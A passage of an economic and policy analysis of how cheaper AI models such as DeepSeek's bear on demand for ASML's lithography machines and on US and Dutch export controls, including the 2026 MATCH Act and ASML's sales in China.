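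Estimates of computing capacity are no more decisive. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Demand for compute therefore didn't collapse when models became cheaper, but its growth didn't speed up either. The slowdown is weak evidence against Fouquet, because growth from a larger base is harder to sustain and chipmakers couldn't supply everything their customers wanted.

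The same figures show that ASML's sales are growing much more slowly than the computing power sold. The computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the four companies' spending is growing about 1.8-fold in 2026, and ASML's sales are growing less than 1.4-fold. The periods don't match exactly, and the totals include things unrelated to AI chips, such as Amazon's warehouses and ASML's machines for older chips. Still, gaps in this direction are expected, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar and per wafer, and ASML's machines print more wafers per hour. A modest increase in demand for compute could easily fail to raise demand for ASML's machines, so Fouquet's argument needs a large increase.

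The shortage makes the effect of cheaper models even harder to see. When customers want more machines than ASML can build, its sales depend on its factories and suppliers. Suppose more efficient models had cut or raised chipmakers' demand for machines by 5 per cent. If ASML was sold out either way, it would deliver the same number of machines in 2027, and only customers' waiting times would differ. ASML's results contradict the fear of January 2025 that sales would suffer in 2026 because models needed fewer chips, but they can't show whether ASML sold more machines than it would have without DeepSeek's savings.

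## What cheaper AI implies for export controls

At ASML's press conference on 29 January 2025, Kim Mackrael of the Wall Street Journal asked Fouquet whether he had learned anything from DeepSeek about how well export controls were working. Governments had tightened these limits on selling chip technology to China. Fouquet said that any answer would be "quite speculative", that he didn't know, and that he "would not draw any conclusion". He said many people would try to, partly because the topic is emotional. He added only that software and algorithms would probably be the most open field in AI.

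The Bloomberg reporter said the Dutch prime minister expected the Trump administration to keep pressing for tighter limits on ASML, and asked whether sales of older DUV machines would suffer. Dassen wouldn't speculate, but said export controls were nothing new and that ASML had managed to work with governments on them for many years.

When Huub Giesbers of the Dutch news agency ANP asked Fouquet about trade wars, he answered that the chip industry had developed as one open system, and that building two makes everything more expensive and slows innovation. But he wouldn't say that a split must hurt ASML in the long run, because two systems "could be more". He presumably meant that two sets of factories might need more machines than one. By his reasoning about DeepSeek, though, more expensive chips should lead to fewer applications and so to lower demand for chips. He didn't say which effect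 would be larger.

### Limits on chips and limits on machines

American limits on AI chips affect what a Chinese company can buy this year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, described how they had changed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published within days of the DeepSeek crash. The United States had barred sales of Nvidia's H100 to China ever since the chip came out. The first rules, from 2022, allowed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, but the government banned it in October 2023. In January 2025 Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is less efficient for training but good at inference.

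Limits on lithography machines work more slowly, because they affect how many advanced chips China's own factories can make in later years. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and that the Dutch government restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023. In October 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems* named the NXT:1980Di as one of the DUV machines still legal to export. A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine lines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but each wafer then takes more machine time and more of the chips are faulty.

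DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which TSMC made for Nvidia in Taiwan. Because DeepSeek didn't depend on Chinese factories for its chips, V3 provides no evidence about the limits on lithography machines. It is also weak evidence about the limits on AI chips, since Nvidia probably shipped the H800s while it was still legal to sell them to China.

### What DeepSeek showed about the controls

Many people drew the conclusion about export controls that Fouquet avoided. The Taipei Times, reporting on ASML's results, wrote that DeepSeek's progress suggested Chinese engineers had found a way around the bans by making better use of limited resources. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the day of the press conference, went further and argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, since engineers who can't get enough chips learn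 to manage with fewer. It added that overly broad controls cost American companies sales abroad and do little for America's lead.

V3's design gives some support to the claim that export controls speed up China's progress by forcing its companies to be more efficient. DeepSeek wrote software to hide the delays from the H800's slow connections, which a company with H100s would have had less reason to do. But most of V3's savings, such as splitting the model into experts and calculating with 8-bit numbers, cut costs on any chip, and companies with plenty of chips want lower costs too. For controls to speed up progress, scarcity also has to raise efficiency by a larger factor than controls reduce the number of chips. If controls leave a company with a fifth of the chips it would have bought, scarcity has to make it more than five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

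Amodei denied that chip scarcity was the main reason for V3's low cost. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and at that rate V3 was no cheaper than expected. The new part, he wrote, was that a Chinese company had got there first. He cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, though he couldn't be certain the reports were true. He guessed that the big American AI companies had two to three times as many. If the reports were right, DeepSeek hadn't been desperately short of chips, and its success didn't mean the controls had failed.

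Amodei argued that the controls would matter in 2026 or 2027, when he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive. He expected building it to take millions of chips. American companies would certainly have the chips, he thought. If China got them too, he feared it could devote more talent and money to military uses and take the lead. If it didn't, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting advantage, because AI can help build better AI. He concluded that DeepSeek made the controls more important than they had been a week earlier.

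Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and gains if DeepSeek can't buy chips, though Amodei wrote that the controls should not be a way to avoid competition. He argued that DeepSeek's reported mix of chips showed that the controls were working, since otherwise it would have bought only H100s. That suggests the controls changed what DeepSeek bought, but not that they made its models much worse. If DeepSeek was about as well supplied as he says, the controls can't have made much difference by then.

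DeepSeek itself has complained of a shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek trails its rivals and so has an obvious reason to blame its supplies, but both statements contradict the idea that efficiency had made chips unimportant to it. Liang's also casts doubt on Amodei's view that the company was hardly more constrained than its American rivals.

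Smuggling could make the question irrelevant. Amodei noted that any H100s DeepSeek owned must have reached it illegally, although Nvidia said DeepSeek's work had complied with the controls. The Taipei Times reported that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought chips through third parties in Singapore. In December 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the US Senate he believed that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China, according to a news summary that ran alongside 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. These reports are consistent with Amodei's view that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Testing his claim would require knowing how many chips got through.

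### Ten times the compute

Suppose one country has 1,000 units of compute, another has 100, and a model with some worrying ability takes 500 units to train. Only the first country can build it. Then someone publishes a method that makes training ten times as efficient, and both countries adopt it. The model now takes 50 units, so the second country can build it with half of its compute. But the first country keeps its advantage, because it can now train a model that would have taken 10,000 units by the old method, while the second can only manage the equivalent of 1,000.

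Whether cheaper AI undermines export controls depends on what the controls are for. If their purpose is to deny China a particular ability, such as designing a certain weapon, more efficient AI defeats them sooner or later. If the purpose is to stay ahead of China, or to be able to run ten times as many copies of a model, the advantage is the same as before. Much of the disagreement over DeepSeek comes from not separating these aims. Those who say the controls failed usually mean that China reached a level of ability it was not supposed to reach, whereas Amodei is thinking of who reaches the next level first.

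One can also work out how long the controls delay a given ability. Let R be the stronger side's advantage in compute, g the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and h the factor by which the weaker side's stock of compute grows each year. The weaker side can do what the stronger side does today after

t = ln R / ln(g·h)

years. With a tenfold advantage and Amodei's guess of fourfold efficiency gains a year, a country whose compute doesn't grow at all needs 20 months to catch up with its rival's present position. If its compute doubled every year, it would need 13 months. Controls strict enough to stop that growth completely would therefore buy seven months. Amodei's team had published a much slower estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020, about 1.68-fold a year. At that rate the two delays would be 4.4 years and 1.9 years, and the same controls would buy two and a half years. The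 faster AI gets cheaper, the less time controls buy before a rival reaches any fixed level of ability.

The calculation assumes that both sides learn the new methods. DeepSeek published its own, and Amodei expected American companies to apply them soon to models costing billions of dollars. If a chip shortage drove Chinese companies to find better methods and they kept them secret, they could close the gap. In the example, a tenfold gain for the weaker side alone would bring it level with the stronger one. But a shortage might also slow efficiency gains at Chinese companies, unless they can copy what others have found, because companies need spare compute to find and test new methods. Amodei says that DeepSeek and the American companies use most of their chips for this work.

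### When a shortage hurts more

Greater efficiency could raise or lower the value of each chip, so it could make a shortage more or less painful. A chip does more work when it runs a more efficient model, but if AI work becomes plentiful, each piece of it is worth less to the buyer.

The demand formula for compute settles this for a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants. If controls hold its compute at a fixed amount C, the most it would pay for one more unit is

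c = (A·η^(ε−1) / C)^(1/ε)

where A is again the general strength of demand, η efficiency and ε the price elasticity. Suppose η rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 1.3, the company would pay 70 per cent more than before for an extra unit of compute. With an elasticity of 0.7, it would pay 63 per cent less. At exactly 1, nothing changes. Controls therefore bind harder in the case where Fouquet is right that cheaper AI raises demand for chips, and they bind less if he is wrong.

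Amodei assumes he is in the first case or close to it. He writes in one place that efficiency gains usually lead companies to spend more on training, and in another that they spend the same huge sum as planned and get a smarter model for it. The second statement implies an elasticity of 1, which would not raise ASML's sales or make a shortage worse. That would still be enough to reject the argument that DeepSeek had made the controls pointless, but not to show that they had become *more* important. For that, Amodei relies on the stakes of the race rather than the price of chips.

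The same formula implies a problem for enforcement, because if a Chinese company will pay 70 per cent more for compute, smugglers can earn more by supplying it. The price that companies will pay also doesn't measure how much the controls matter to a government's security. An army may want a few thousand chips for a purpose that no commercial customer would pay for, and a shortage that costs Chinese companies a great deal may not affect that purpose.

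### The fight over DUV machines in 2026

By late 2026 the main dispute over ASML's machines concerned the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties put before the US Congress in April. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to adopt America's limits on selling advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers and servicing those machines. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the limits on that country's equipment directly, Stanciuc reports. The bill covers more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

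The ban on servicing could reduce chip production much sooner than a ban on sales. A chipmaker that can't buy new lithography machines can still use its old ones, but they need spare parts and regular maintenance. Without these, the machines run for fewer hours and the factory produces fewer wafers.

The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 5 December, 葉 reported that Congress expected to hold the final vote before its year-end recess. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, says keeping advanced chipmaking equipment out of China is necessary to stop it building its own chip industry.

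The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying allies should negotiate export controls with each other. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had answered the EU's questions by calling the bill an initiative of Congress alone.

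ASML's objection resembles the Brookings argument about software. In October Dassen told reporters that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported that Fouquet saw no competitive threat from Chinese lithography makers, because they had made little progress and lacked motivation. The two statements are consistent, because Chinese chipmakers have little reason to accept inferior local machines while they can buy from ASML, but would have a reason if a ban stopped those sales.

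But machines take far longer to develop than algorithms. Fouquet said at the January 2025 press conference that ASML had started work on High NA, its newest type of EUV machine, in 2014, and that the first customers accepted theirs at the end of 2024. ASML took those ten years even though it already led the field. Chinese engineers can respond to a shortage of chips with better software within months, as DeepSeek may have done. If they have to build their own lithography machines, the ban could hold back Chinese chip production for many years, even if Dassen is right about the eventual result.

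More efficient models would soften the effect of export controls in the meantime. If a task needs a tenth of the compute, slower chips from DUV lines can do work that once required the best chips from EUV lines. China could reach a given level of ability with less advanced machines, but it would still trail a rival that ran the same models on more and better chips.

### What ASML earns in China

ASML had money at stake in Mackrael's question. If Fouquet had said that DeepSeek proved the controls useless, he would have been arguing for his own sales against the governments that restrict them. If he had said that the controls worked, he would have helped the case for more. China was ASML's largest market in 2024, and its share has since changed a good deal:

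| Period | China's share | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29% | Machine sales |
| 2024 | 41% | Machine sales |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | Machine sales |
| 2025 | Nearly a third | Revenue |
| 2026 (expected) | About 20% | Total sales |

Dassen attributed the 2024 figure to old orders. Until 2022 ASML could supply only about 40 per cent of what Chinese customers asked for, and it delivered much of the rest in 2023 and 2024, once it had more capacity. On ASML's investor call in January 2025 he said he expected China to return to a "low 20%" share of total sales that year. But The Edge Singapore reported that China was again the company's biggest market in the third quarter of 2025, and Stanciuc puts China's share for the year at nearly a third. That October ASML (2025) forecast a significant fall in its Chinese sales for 2026.

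China's share of ASML's sales has fallen more than the amount Chinese customers spend. In 2024, China's 41 per cent share of machine sales was about €8.9 billion. For 2026, a 20 per cent share of the €43–45 billion in total sales that ASML forecast in July would be about €9 billion. Only the 2026 figure includes service and upgrades, so Chinese customers are probably buying somewhat less than they did, but their share has halved mostly because other customers are buying much more. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong and that new factories there should support it in 2027 and beyond.

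Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML depend on how much of its business in China they assume it would lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, nearly everything ASML sells in China. Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's analysts estimate 2028 revenue would be 10 per cent lower than they had projected, and earnings per share about 12 per cent lower. In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its income from servicing the most advanced DUV machines in China, and Chinese demand for less advanced equipment would fall by about a third. As long as customers elsewhere want more machines than ASML can build, it could sell them some of the machines meant for China, but it could not replace the lost service income this way.
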